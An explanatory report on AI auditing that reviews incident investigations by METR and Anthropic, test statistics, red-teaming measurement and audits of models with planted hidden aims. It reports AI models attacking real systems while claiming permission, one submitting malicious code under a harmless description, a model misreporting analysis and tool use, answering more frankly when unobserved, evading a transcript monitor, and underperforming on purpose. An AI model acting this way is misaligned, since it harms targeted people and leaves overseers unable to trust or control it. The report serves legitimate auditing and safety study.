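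Another question was whether to trust the analysis. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the short chunks of text that models process), so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. This cost an estimated $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The model left a large amount of data out of an early chart and reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. It also summarised a case in which an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, without making clear that this was deceptive. METR did not catch the model lying, but isn't confident that it would have noticed.

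METR also ran twelve automated searches across the full set of transcripts, and each can be read as a question. One looked for agents that had tried to warn a human. It found between three and six that had considered doing so and none that had tried. METR had no time to make much use of the latest results from three of the searches, including one about how the agents organised themselves into teams. An auditor can therefore have both the tool and the data to answer a question but not the time.

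OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR also acknowledges that, while drafting and editing, it had in mind that the report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future. It stands by its conclusions, but readers have to take part of its account on trust.

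### Anthropic's assessment of its own models

All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside firm. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

Anthropic wanted to know whether there were other cases. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across that set, which contained a fourth incident, in August while gathering material to share with METR for an outside investigation. They then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those and found no further cases of similar or greater severity.

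The assessment is mainly about why the models acted as they did. A harmful action doesn't settle this, because the model may have had a benign reason, as *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out. Anthropic's staff used four methods, and each has a weakness:

- They read the reasoning that the models had written down, but models don't write down everything that affects their actions.
- They cut a transcript off part way through, inserted a question and recorded the model's answer. The answers varied with the wording.
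- They edited a transcript, for instance by adding a sign that the target was real, and ran the model again from that point. The edited situation may not closely match the original one.
- They used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. These tools can produce false descriptions, so Anthropic treats their results as weak evidence.

Staff often asked whether a model thought its surroundings were real and whether it thought it had permission. A model could say that its target was real and still claim to be authorised. In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's. When staff questioned it part way through, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it was authorised to enter the system. When they asked who had given permission and whether that covered a real company, it conceded every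 time that it had no permission.

The edited transcripts fit these answers. Opus 4.7 acted against the company in about 69% of reruns of the original transcript and in 67% when staff added evidence that the company was real. When they added a notice that access was not permitted, the rate fell to 23%, and most of the remaining cases involved only reading. A firm instruction from the operator reduced the rate to zero. An auditor who had asked only "did the model know what it was doing?" could easily have missed that the notice about access changed the model's behavior far more than the evidence that the company was real.

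Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal evidence of their actions. But when staff asked Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, whether it might be causing real harm, it admitted the possibility in only 13% of its answers. It did so in 27% when staff described the answer as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. An investigator could therefore report that a model hid no evidence of its actions and still not know whether it answers frankly when it expects the operators to read its answer.

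Staff also tested whether the company's monitoring would have caught the incidents. One monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When staff removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Anthropic could not find a single root cause in training, but concluded that it had probably made Mythos 5 worse by leaving out some training tasks meant to teach the model to respect boundaries. It also couldn't establish how newer models would behave in a real incident. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. But the two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were fake.

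Anthropic's staff could ask about training and other incidents, which METR's agreement with OpenAI had excluded. They could also rerun the models involved. METR couldn't do this with the main model in the OpenAI incident because OpenAI had deactivated it and closed access even to its own researchers. But Anthropic was assessing its own product. It has since signed an agreement for METR to investigate the same incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

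This difference in access is a good reason to consider prescribed questions as well as the ones auditors have investigated. METR's July list shows that outside auditors need to know about training, which would not be clear from what METR investigated at OpenAI.

### Turning a remark into a question

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Anthropic thought Claude had attacked real targets because the model believed they were part of a simulation. In September, the company regretted making strong claims about "what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed".

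A coder who turns this remark into a question might first write, "Did Claude believe that the internet was simulated?" This question is close to the remark but applies only to these incidents. It is also hard to answer, since Anthropic's own researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

"Can we trust what the model says?" would be too broad a question, because it would also cover a chatbot that gets a date wrong. An auditor would check a date quite differently from a motive.

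A better version is "Did the model act for the reason it gave?" This applies to any model that explains its actions. An auditor can test it by changing whatever the reason refers to and seeing whether the action changes. If Mythos 5 had continued only because it believed the internet was simulated, evidence that the internet was real should have stopped it.

Anthropic ran this test by rerunning Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to its most harmful plan. Added evidence that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which the model said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but its actions hardly changed. When staff inserted an explicit statement that the system was live and on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route, although in 22% of reruns it then looked for a simulated one. Its stated reason therefore seems to be at most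 part of the explanation for its actions.

Liang's list includes the question of what reason the model gives for an action. That question is easier than the question of what reason affected the action, and the two should stay separate.

### The list

The following 25 questions draw on the two investigations, the interviews with auditors and METR's July list. No auditor has rated them, so they are ordered by theme, not importance.

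| Theme | Question | Who asked it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is deployed | Which models are involved, and are they public, internal or only for testing? | Outside investigators | METR |
| | What instructions did the model receive? | Outside investigators | METR |
| | Would the company's safeguards have stopped this? | Company staff | Anthropic |
| What was tested | Is the tested version the one other people use? | An auditor | Interviews with 35 practitioners |
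| | What did this score measure, and with which settings? | Users of published results | Reuel and colleagues |
| | Do the test inputs resemble real use? | An auditor | Interviews with 35 practitioners |
| | Was the test cut off from the internet? | Company staff | Anthropic |
| | Could the model complete the task within the rules? | Outside investigators and company staff | METR, Anthropic |
| How often it fails | How often do attacks succeed, where and how badly? | Evaluators in online commerce | Park and colleagues |
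| | Has this happened in runs that nobody has examined? | Company staff | Anthropic |
| Why it did this | What did each agent do, when and with which others? | Outside investigators | METR |
| | What was the model trying to achieve? | Outside investigators | METR |
| | Did the model treat its surroundings as real? | Company staff | Anthropic |
| | Did the model treat its action as permitted? | Company staff | Anthropic |
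| | Is the reason the model gives the one that affected its action? | Company staff | Anthropic |
| | What in the model's training led to this? | Company staff | Anthropic |
| Whether it behaves the same unobserved | Did the model conceal anything, and from whom? | Outside investigators and company staff | METR, Anthropic |
| | Does the model answer differently when it expects nobody to check? | Company staff | Anthropic |
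| | Would the model do the same outside a simulation? | Company staff | Anthropic |
| | Would the model have done something worse in other circumstances? | Prescribed for investigators | The Decoder |
| What changed | Does the failure recur after a repair or in a newer version? | Evaluators in online commerce and company staff | Park and colleagues, Anthropic |
| | Has the testing tool changed since the last audit? | Evaluators in online commerce | Park and colleagues |
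| Whether the audit can be trusted | How much of the relevant activity do the records cover? | Outside investigators | METR |
| | Could the model or anyone else have altered the records? | Outside investigators | METR |
| | How reliable is the AI that analysed the records? | Outside investigators and company staff | METR, Anthropic |

The list merges questions that call for the same kind of evidence. METR asked separately about the sequence of events and about collaboration, but it answered both largely by tracing who had sent which message and when, so they share a row. Questions about repairs and newer versions share a row because an auditor would rerun the same test for either. Questions about reality and permission have separate rows because Opus 4.7 responded to evidence about one but not the other. Another coder might reasonably have grouped the questions differently, and nobody has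 measured how closely two coders would agree.

The number of questions under a theme is a poor measure of its importance. Eighteen of the 25 questions come only from the METR and Anthropic investigations, both of which followed hacking incidents during tests. People investigating an incident want to know why it happened, and questions about why form the largest theme in the list. An auditor doing a routine check before a product's release might have ten questions about versions and settings and none about motives. Nobody has yet published a comparable record of such a check by government testers, so the list may be missing many of their questions.

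Published reports also overrepresent questions that got answers. An outside auditor may not ask about training data if she expects the company to refuse, so her most serious unmet needs could be missing from anything she publishes. The best way to find them would be to watch her work or ask what she gave up on.

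## Questions about how often a model fails and what the tests cover

Auditors mostly use benchmarks and red-teaming to find out how often a model fails in use, what they haven't tested and whether a fix worked. These methods often establish less than auditors would like, partly because of simple arithmetic.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose an auditor runs 3,000 test conversations with a chatbot and finds no failures. She can't conclude that it never fails, because she may have been lucky. If the chatbot fails in a share p of conversations, and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n conversations is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with her result, she sets this chance to 5% and solves for p:

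- (1 − p)^n = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3
- p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small

If a model shows no failures in 3,000 test conversations, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its failure rate at 3/3,000, or 0.1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had operated on more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

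At a failure rate of 0.1%, a chatbot that has ten million conversations a day would fail 10,000 times a day. Popular products may well have that much traffic, since OpenAI has more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). The true number of failures could be far lower, but the test can't establish that. To lower the upper bound to ten failures a day, the auditor would need three million conversations without a failure.

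The bound also covers only detected failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before interpreting a count of zero. If the auditor's grading software catches only half of all failures, her upper bound doubles to 0.2%, or 20,000 failures a day.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates which claims eight widely used test sets could support. The table gives the chance that a model completes a test with no failures.

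| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 36.8% |

AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight sets has 2,100. A model that fails once in 100 prompts will almost always fail at least once on AdvBench, but one that fails once in 1,000 will more often than not get through all 520 prompts without failing.

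Kaur rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. If an auditor is deciding whether a model's failure rate is 1% or 0.5%, a run on AdvBench with no failures multiplies the odds of the lower rate by about 14. If she is deciding between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result multiplies them by only 1.3. Even 100,000 prompts with no failures can't double the odds of the lower rate if it is half the higher one and the higher one is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Auditors who worry about very rare catastrophes therefore need other evidence.

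The paper also claims, correctly, that at a 1% failure rate a clean run on AdvBench is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. This is less surprising than it sounds, because a model that fails 1% of the time would fail about five times in 520 prompts, so even a single failure favours a rate below 1%.

An auditor can learn more from a small test by estimating each prompt's chance of causing a failure. A model may refuse a request for chlorine gas instructions 99 times and comply the hundredth time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated this chance for each prompt. They found that the highest chance in a set of prompts rises predictably as the set grows, so they fitted a line to the ten highest values (on a logarithmic scale) and extended it. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts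 about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

The method is accurate enough for a warning, but not for a precise failure rate. Most of the experiments also used the probability of particular words, such as "bleach", as a stand-in for useful instructions. The method assumes that test prompts come from the same source as real ones, which is often false.

### When prompts are too alike

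The rule of three requires independent trials, but people who build test sets often write a modest number of templates and produce many variants of each. A test with 25 variants of one request is less informative than a test with 25 different requests.

Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent prompts by dividing the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m is the average number of prompts in a family, and ρ measures how strongly results within a family are correlated, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. If the auditor's 3,000 prompts came in families of 25 and ρ was 0.1, the divisor would be 3.4, and her prompts would give only as much information as about 880 independent ones. Her upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 0.1% to 0.34%, or 34,000 failures a day.

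She also has to be clear about what she is counting. Kaur gives the example of Claude 2, which Anthropic tested on 328 prompts, with five replies to each. Anthropic reported that four prompts had led to at least one reply more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, but users receive replies, and anywhere from 4 to 20 of the 1,640 replies could have been harmful.

Independent attempts are even harder to count when the red-teamers are human. An expert who sends 100 messages, basing each one on the reply to the last, has made one attempt, not 100. For a second independent attempt, someone else would have to start over without knowing what the first expert learned.

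### When prompts don't resemble real use

Even with independent prompts, the bound applies only to conversations like the ones in the test. If all 3,000 test conversations were in English, the chatbot could fail in half of its Portuguese conversations without affecting the result. If 4% of real conversations were in Portuguese, there would be 200,000 failures a day in Portuguese alone, 20 times the auditor's bound.

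Kaur compared prompts from two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chats. Kaur converted each text into a list of numbers and measured how similar the lists were. The benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.057 to the real queries. A second way of converting the texts gave nearly the same result.

This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a set of harmful requests should differ from ordinary chats. A comparison with real attackers' requests would matter more, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of those.

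*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) recommends multiplying a model's failure rate on harmful requests by how common such requests are in real conversations to estimate how often it fails in use. For example, a chatbot that complied with 10 of an auditor's 2,000 requests for help with something dangerous has a failure rate of 0.5% on those requests. If one real conversation in 10,000 contains such a request, ten million conversations a day would contain 1,000 of them and produce about five failures. This estimate assumes that real requests are no better disguised than the auditor's.

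The most direct solution is to test with real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take conversations that people had with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then checks the replies for 20 kinds of failure, from sexual content to lying about tool use. After release, the researchers run the same grader on real traffic to check their forecasts.

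One study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases to test whether replaying conversations can predict changes in how often a model fails. For failures that became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI also has a set of difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave, but it covers only prohibited content. On the changes that both methods could predict, replaying conversations got the direction right 92% of the time, while the difficult prompts did so 54% of the time, little better than chance.

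Forecasting the actual rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the rates would stay the same as the previous model's. The largest error was for cases where the model used the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the test setup and the live product, which engineers may be able to fix.

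Outsiders can use the same method with WildChat, a public set of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. That is surprisingly good for an outside auditor. But *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports errors about 37 times larger for the failures most closely tied to agents, such as misreporting finished work. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, so it is a poor guide to what a model will do during hours of work with tools.

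### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

Red-teamers often summarise their results as an attack success rate, usually the share of harmful requests for which an attack got the model to comply. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a position paper for the NeurIPS 2025 conference, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that such rates often don't support the comparisons people make with them.

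Studies allow different numbers of tries, which makes their success rates hard to compare. Huang and colleagues reported that their method succeeded on 89% of requests and a rival method on 31%. But they collected 392 replies to each request with their own method and counted the most promising one, while they collected only one reply with the rival method. If a request works 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%.

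Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how well repetition alone worked. They sent a Llama 2 model 160 undisguised requests, 50 times each, with the randomness of its replies turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. Another team had reported success rates of 31% for trying the same requests once and 88% for the best of 17 sophisticated attacks. The two teams used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but much of the best attack's apparent advantage could come from repeated tries.

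A model's failure rate can mean the chance that it fails on a single try or the chance that it fails at least once in many tries, such as 50. Both measures are valid, but an auditor needs to know which one she is reading. The single-try rate better describes what happens when an ordinary user asks once, while the many-try rate accounts for a determined attacker who can try 50 times.

Some of the 160 requests labeled "harmful" were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Complying with the ten requests about political activities would clearly have broken OpenAI's rules in only one case. A high rate of compliance with such requests is not evidence that a model is unsafe.

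Errors in judging success can also create false differences between models' measured success rates. Let α be the true success rate, T the share of successful attacks that the judge labels correctly, and F the share of failed attacks that it labels as successes. On average, the measured rate is Tα + F(1 − α). In an example from the paper, two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time about each. The measured rate is 60% for the first model, where T is 90% and F is 30%, but 46% for the second, where T is 76% and F is 16%. In practice, two judges often labelled one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of responding as harmful, which they rarely did with other models.

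A judge's errors distort the measured failure rate even more when failures are rare. If the true rate is 0.1%, a judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies will flag about 1.1% of all replies. More than nine in ten of those flags will be false alarms, so somebody has to check them by hand.

Safety benchmarks can use the same name for different measures. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogued 195 benchmarks and found that some count every successful attack, some count only distinct strategies, and others grade how severe the result was.

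A failed attack is informative only if it would probably have succeeded against an unsafe model and failed against an acceptable one. In Kaur's invented example, a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so a single failed campaign multiplies the odds that a model is acceptable by nine. If the campaign still succeeded against 90% of unsafe models but also against 85% of acceptable ones, a failure would multiply those odds by only 1.5.

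Kaur's calculation is a good argument for skilled red-teaming. It shows that one failed campaign of the more discriminating kind provides as much evidence as about 4,400 benchmark prompts without a failure, when the question is whether a model's failure rate is 0.1% or 0.05%. But an auditor can't claim evidence that strong without measuring how often the campaign succeeds against a model known to have the dangerous ability. AI companies routinely build such models, but hardly any publish the results of these tests.

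### What automated testing can and can't find

Automated tests are quick to run and easy to repeat. The Brazilian bank Nubank tests its customer service agents with simulated customers and can run 100 conversations in under ten minutes, according to *Screen Before You Serve* (2026). These tests caught failed tool calls and a badly configured server before any customer encountered them. The bank can also rerun them whenever somebody changes the agent, which would be tedious for human testers.

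Several studies have found that automated attackers discover more weaknesses than human red-teamers on standard benchmarks, faster and at lower cost. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, accepts this but argues that people are still needed. A benchmark contains a fixed list of harms, so an automated attacker can search the list thoroughly without discovering that a harm is missing from it.

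Gaikwad tested this by giving a small, older Llama model 75 harmful requests in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. None of the model's 75 replies in English were unsafe, compared with 35 of its 375 replies in the other languages. The paper reports that a gap this large would arise by chance about 0.1% of the time.

That calculation treats the 375 translated requests as independent, although they are the same 75 requests in five languages. The result also holds under a stricter check that compares each request with its English version. In Tagalog, which had the fewest unsafe replies, five requests got unsafe replies after getting safe ones in English, and none did the reverse. If the language made no difference, all five changes would go in that direction only about 3% of the time (0.5^5). The grading is a bigger source of doubt, because another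 small AI model did it and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba replies. The experiment is decent evidence that English tests can miss failures in other languages, but it doesn't establish how many.

Similar mistakes have happened in medicine. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, mostly on light-skinned people. Gaikwad cites a 2020 study in which the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white ones, a gap that more tests on light-skinned people would not have revealed.

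Safety benchmarks have large gaps in what they cover. Solanke found that 165 of 195 benchmarks were only in English. Yu and colleagues found that 170 of 210 benchmarks used prepared prompts to test only for known risks, while just two were designed to find failures that nobody had foreseen. Only 34% included a statement of which risks they left out, which would be easy for the others to add.

Companies can add a test for a harm once somebody reports it. Gaikwad acknowledges that this helps, but points out that databases of AI incidents rely mostly on English-language news, so they may never record a failure that affects Yoruba speakers.

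The claim that automation can't find missing harms is probably too strong, however. Williams and colleagues also had an automated auditor search replayed conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour beyond those on their list. It would have found the calculator habit before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to have it. But that is a single, fairly common failure, and they already knew about it when they ran the search. The conversations also came from real users, so they covered a much wider range of situations than a benchmark does. Even so, a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably be missing from a sample of one million.

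Nubank's simulated agents use fake versions of any tool that would change something, so the tests can't show what a wrong action would do to a real account.

### Whether a fix worked

Checking whether a known attack still works takes fairly few attempts if the attack often succeeded before. Suppose a red-teamer finds a disguised request that gets instructions for a poison one time in five, and the company adds a filter. If the filter made no difference, 14 refusals in a row would happen only about 4% of the time (0.8^14). If the attack had worked only one time in a hundred, she would need 299 refusals in a row to be about as confident that the filter helped.

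Checking whether the fix reduced a whole category of failures takes far more prompts. Kaur calculates that an auditor needs about 3,700 prompts for each version of a model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is only 23%. These figures treat the two sets of results as separate samples. An auditor who sends the same prompts to both versions and compares the results prompt by prompt may need fewer.

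Failure rates in real traffic are also hard to interpret. Williams and colleagues found that they typically varied more during a single release than between one release and the next, perhaps partly because OpenAI changed the model's instructions during a release. If failures become less common in the week after a fix, users may have been asking for different things. Replaying the same conversations with the old and new versions would rule out that explanation.

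A fix can also work by making the model refuse too much. Solanke describes a benchmark, NESSiE, that guards against this with paired tasks. The model must withhold information from someone who shouldn't have it and give it to someone who should, so a model that refuses everyone gets no credit.

The hardest question is whether the fix covers attacks that nobody has tried. Attackers have got around safeguards by putting a request in the past tense, translating it, encoding it or presenting it as role-play. An auditor can test some of these variants, preferably ones the company hasn't seen, because a company can easily train a model to refuse a particular list of prompts. The model may also recognise that it is being tested, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as a growing problem.

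### Which of these questions auditors can answer

The question about fixes needs two verdicts, because it is much easier to retest a known attack than to rule out new ones.

| Question | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How often does it fail in use? | Partly answerable | Replayed conversations give rough rates for common failures in ordinary chats, but not for very rare failures, and outsiders lack good data on agents |
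| What have we not tested? | Open | Auditors can list the gaps they know about, but no method establishes that the list is complete |
| Does the known attack still work after the fix? | Answerable | An auditor can repeat it enough times to rule out luck, if she can test the version in use |
| Did the fix solve the wider problem? | Partly answerable | A large enough test can detect a lower failure rate on the kinds of attack it includes, but new kinds may still work |

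## Questions about why a model acted and whether it acts the same when untested

Models can fail for very different reasons. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) traced one model's willingness to help an employee secretly get around a safety review and legal oversight to a line in its instructions telling it to be "direct, honest, and bold". An operator could delete that line. If training had instead given the model a general tendency to help people escape oversight, deleting the line would do little good. A failure rate doesn't show which explanation is right, so auditors need other tools to predict what a model will do next.

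### Finding out why a model did something

Auditors who ask why a model acted as it did may be asking about the prompt, what happened inside the model, or its training. They can get the best evidence about the prompt, because they can change it and run the model again.

Karvonen and colleagues automated this. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real chats, and collected 30 replies to each. Another AI model read the replies and flagged unexpected behaviour. An AI agent then ran 5 to 15 experiments on each case, editing the prompt each time and measuring how often the behaviour still occurred. A separate judge checked whether the experiments supported the agent's explanation. A complete investigation cost about $1 to $2.

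In one case, Google's Gemma model had to explain a short program with a function called randomNum. In 26 of 30 replies, it got the range of randomNum(10, 2) wrong, typically giving 2 to 9 when the right answer is 2 to 11. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30 replies, so the original names had probably misled it.

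An outside auditor who has the full prompt can run such experiments through a company's API, as long as the company still offers the model. METR could not do this with the main model in the OpenAI incident. The method also has limits. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the agent's written explanations to be partly wrong or to miss important causes. Their main results also exclude erratic behaviour, such as a story's heroine changing from Sarah to Anna after a trivial edit. Auditors will encounter such failures too, and may find no edit that explains them.

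Investigators often start by reading a model's written reasoning, which is quicker but less reliable. Karvonen and colleagues found that the causes of many behaviours were hard to predict from the reasoning, and that the reasoning sometimes misrepresented the cause.

This problem may be getting worse. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

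An auditor can also ask the model why it acted. The answer would be especially useful if models had inside knowledge of their own behaviour, which Karvonen and colleagues tested. They trained two small models, on the same kind of data, to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted its own behaviour only as well as the other model did. Earlier studies had mixed results, but there is little reason yet to treat a model's account of itself as better than a well-informed outsider's guess.

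### What interpretability adds

Interpretability researchers examine a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing text. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether three tools for examining this activity help predict how a model's behaviour will change when its prompt is edited. One tool answers questions about the activity, another describes it in ordinary language, and the third breaks it down into labelled features. Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model than the one being studied, read a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, then estimated whether the edit would change the behaviour. None of the tools improved its estimates, and the result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

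The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected the two. When an edit changed the behaviour, the tool that writes descriptions explicitly stated the causal link only 0.6% of the time.

Defenders of interpretability say its tools are more useful for suggesting explanations than for choosing between them. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which the tools had suggested an explanation, and found that Claude Opus could guess each one from a description of the behaviour alone. Four cases is a small sample, and a model that can guess the right cause may also guess several wrong ones.

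A more serious objection is that the experiment covered only questions an auditor could answer by editing the prompt, without an interpretability tool. Companies use these tools where no such check exists, for example to find out whether a model recognised a test without saying so. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge this, but consider failure on the checkable questions a bad sign for the uncheckable ones. That seems right, although a tool could be poor at linking causes to effects and still be good at detecting a single thought.

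Lindsey writes that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore moved towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months, including finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. This is good evidence that investigators need such tools, but it doesn't show that the tools already work.

Causes in training are even harder to establish. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic (2026) attributed its models' break-ins partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. These explanations describe what the models did more than how training produced it, and Anthropic's later assessment found no single root cause.

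### Searching for aims that researchers planted

If an audit of a real model finds no hidden aim, nobody can check whether it missed one. Researchers get around this by planting an aim in a model and asking auditors to find it.

In the best-known example, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the program that scored its replies during training, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective.

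People can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They planted 14 behaviours, such as quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. To plant each one, they trained some models on documents describing it and others on conversations demonstrating it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. Each behaviour appears in four models, for a total of 56.

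The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then named ten behaviours the model might have. A run succeeded if any of the ten was right. The researchers did 16 runs for every combination of model and tool.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) later tested a new tool on the same models. They made hundreds of variants of one model, each with known behaviours, and trained a small add-on that gets any variant to describe what it has learned.

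| Tool the agent had besides ordinary chat | Access it needs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations by Petri, an automated auditor | Ordinary chat | 30.9% |
| Generated texts for the model to continue | Control over the raw input | 58.0% |
| Generated prompts that get the model to write the user's next message | Control over the raw input | 53.2% |
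| Generated openings for the model's own replies | Control over the raw input | 51.6% |
| Best tool for examining or altering internal activity | Model internals | 44% |
| Altering internal activity to make the model more honest | Model internals | 22.3% |
| Introspection adapter | Model internals | 59% |

Shenoy and colleagues report the 44% and 59% figures and put the best earlier tool at 53%. Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their own tool, so the adapter may lead by only one point.

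Three tools that only feed text to the model did better than every earlier tool that uses the model's internals. But an outside auditor may not be able to use those three either, because a company's public interface may not allow enough control over the input.

The averages also hide large differences between models. The best text tool succeeded 87% and 83% of the time on the two groups trained on documents. Its overall average of 58.0% implies a success rate of only about 31% on models trained on conversations. The tool asks a model to continue text, so it probably works best on models that learned their behaviour from documents. On models trained on conversations with the stronger method against confessing, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

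### Where AI auditors go wrong

A tool can produce the right evidence without helping the agent that uses it. Sheshadri and colleagues found three reasons for this.

Agents often failed to use the tools they had. When the agent could have a model continue raw text but had to write the starting texts itself, it never used this tool in two thirds of runs. It did much better when another model generated a varied set of starting texts for it.

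Tools could also distract the agent. When it read Petri's summaries, it asked the model about a third as many questions as it did without them, and missed behaviours that ordinary chat would have revealed. Altering a model's internal activity to make the model more honest led it to claim faults it didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

Finally, agents sometimes saw the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One planted behaviour was to become more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for flattery.

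*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) adds that an AI auditor's results can depend on the background material it is given. Two people using the same AI auditor on the same model could therefore reach different conclusions if they give it different codebases or earlier transcripts.

A model with an introspection adapter may describe its habits without revealing the aim behind them. Shenoy and colleagues tried an adapter on a copy of the model from the 2025 experiment, which had learned 52 related behaviours that all served a single objective. In 100 replies, the copy described 16 of the behaviours, compared with two without the adapter, but it never stated the objective.

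The adapter also produced false alarms. Shenoy and colleagues used it on two models that deliberately underperformed in tests. An earlier team of auditors had failed to identify these models reliably with ten methods. With the adapter, 33.0% of the two models' replies mentioned underperforming on purpose, but so did 15.8% of replies from models that didn't do this. One such reply therefore only about doubles the odds that a model underperforms on purpose.

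### Why natural problems may be harder to find

Planted problems are a useful test of tools, but several studies suggest that the success rates are too optimistic for real models.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks in models, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. A tool that answers questions about a model's internal activity identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average. The rate was 10.8% when the researchers had built the quirk into a stage of the model's normal training, which is closer to how a natural problem would arise, and 16.3% when the model had picked up the quirk by imitating another model's replies.

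The tools generally worked best when they could compare a model with a version from before it had the quirk. An auditor examining a finished product often won't have that earlier version. The experiments used very small models, though, and tools are improving. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey reported preliminary results in *Circuits Updates* from a better version of one of the tools that Szablewski and colleagues had tested.

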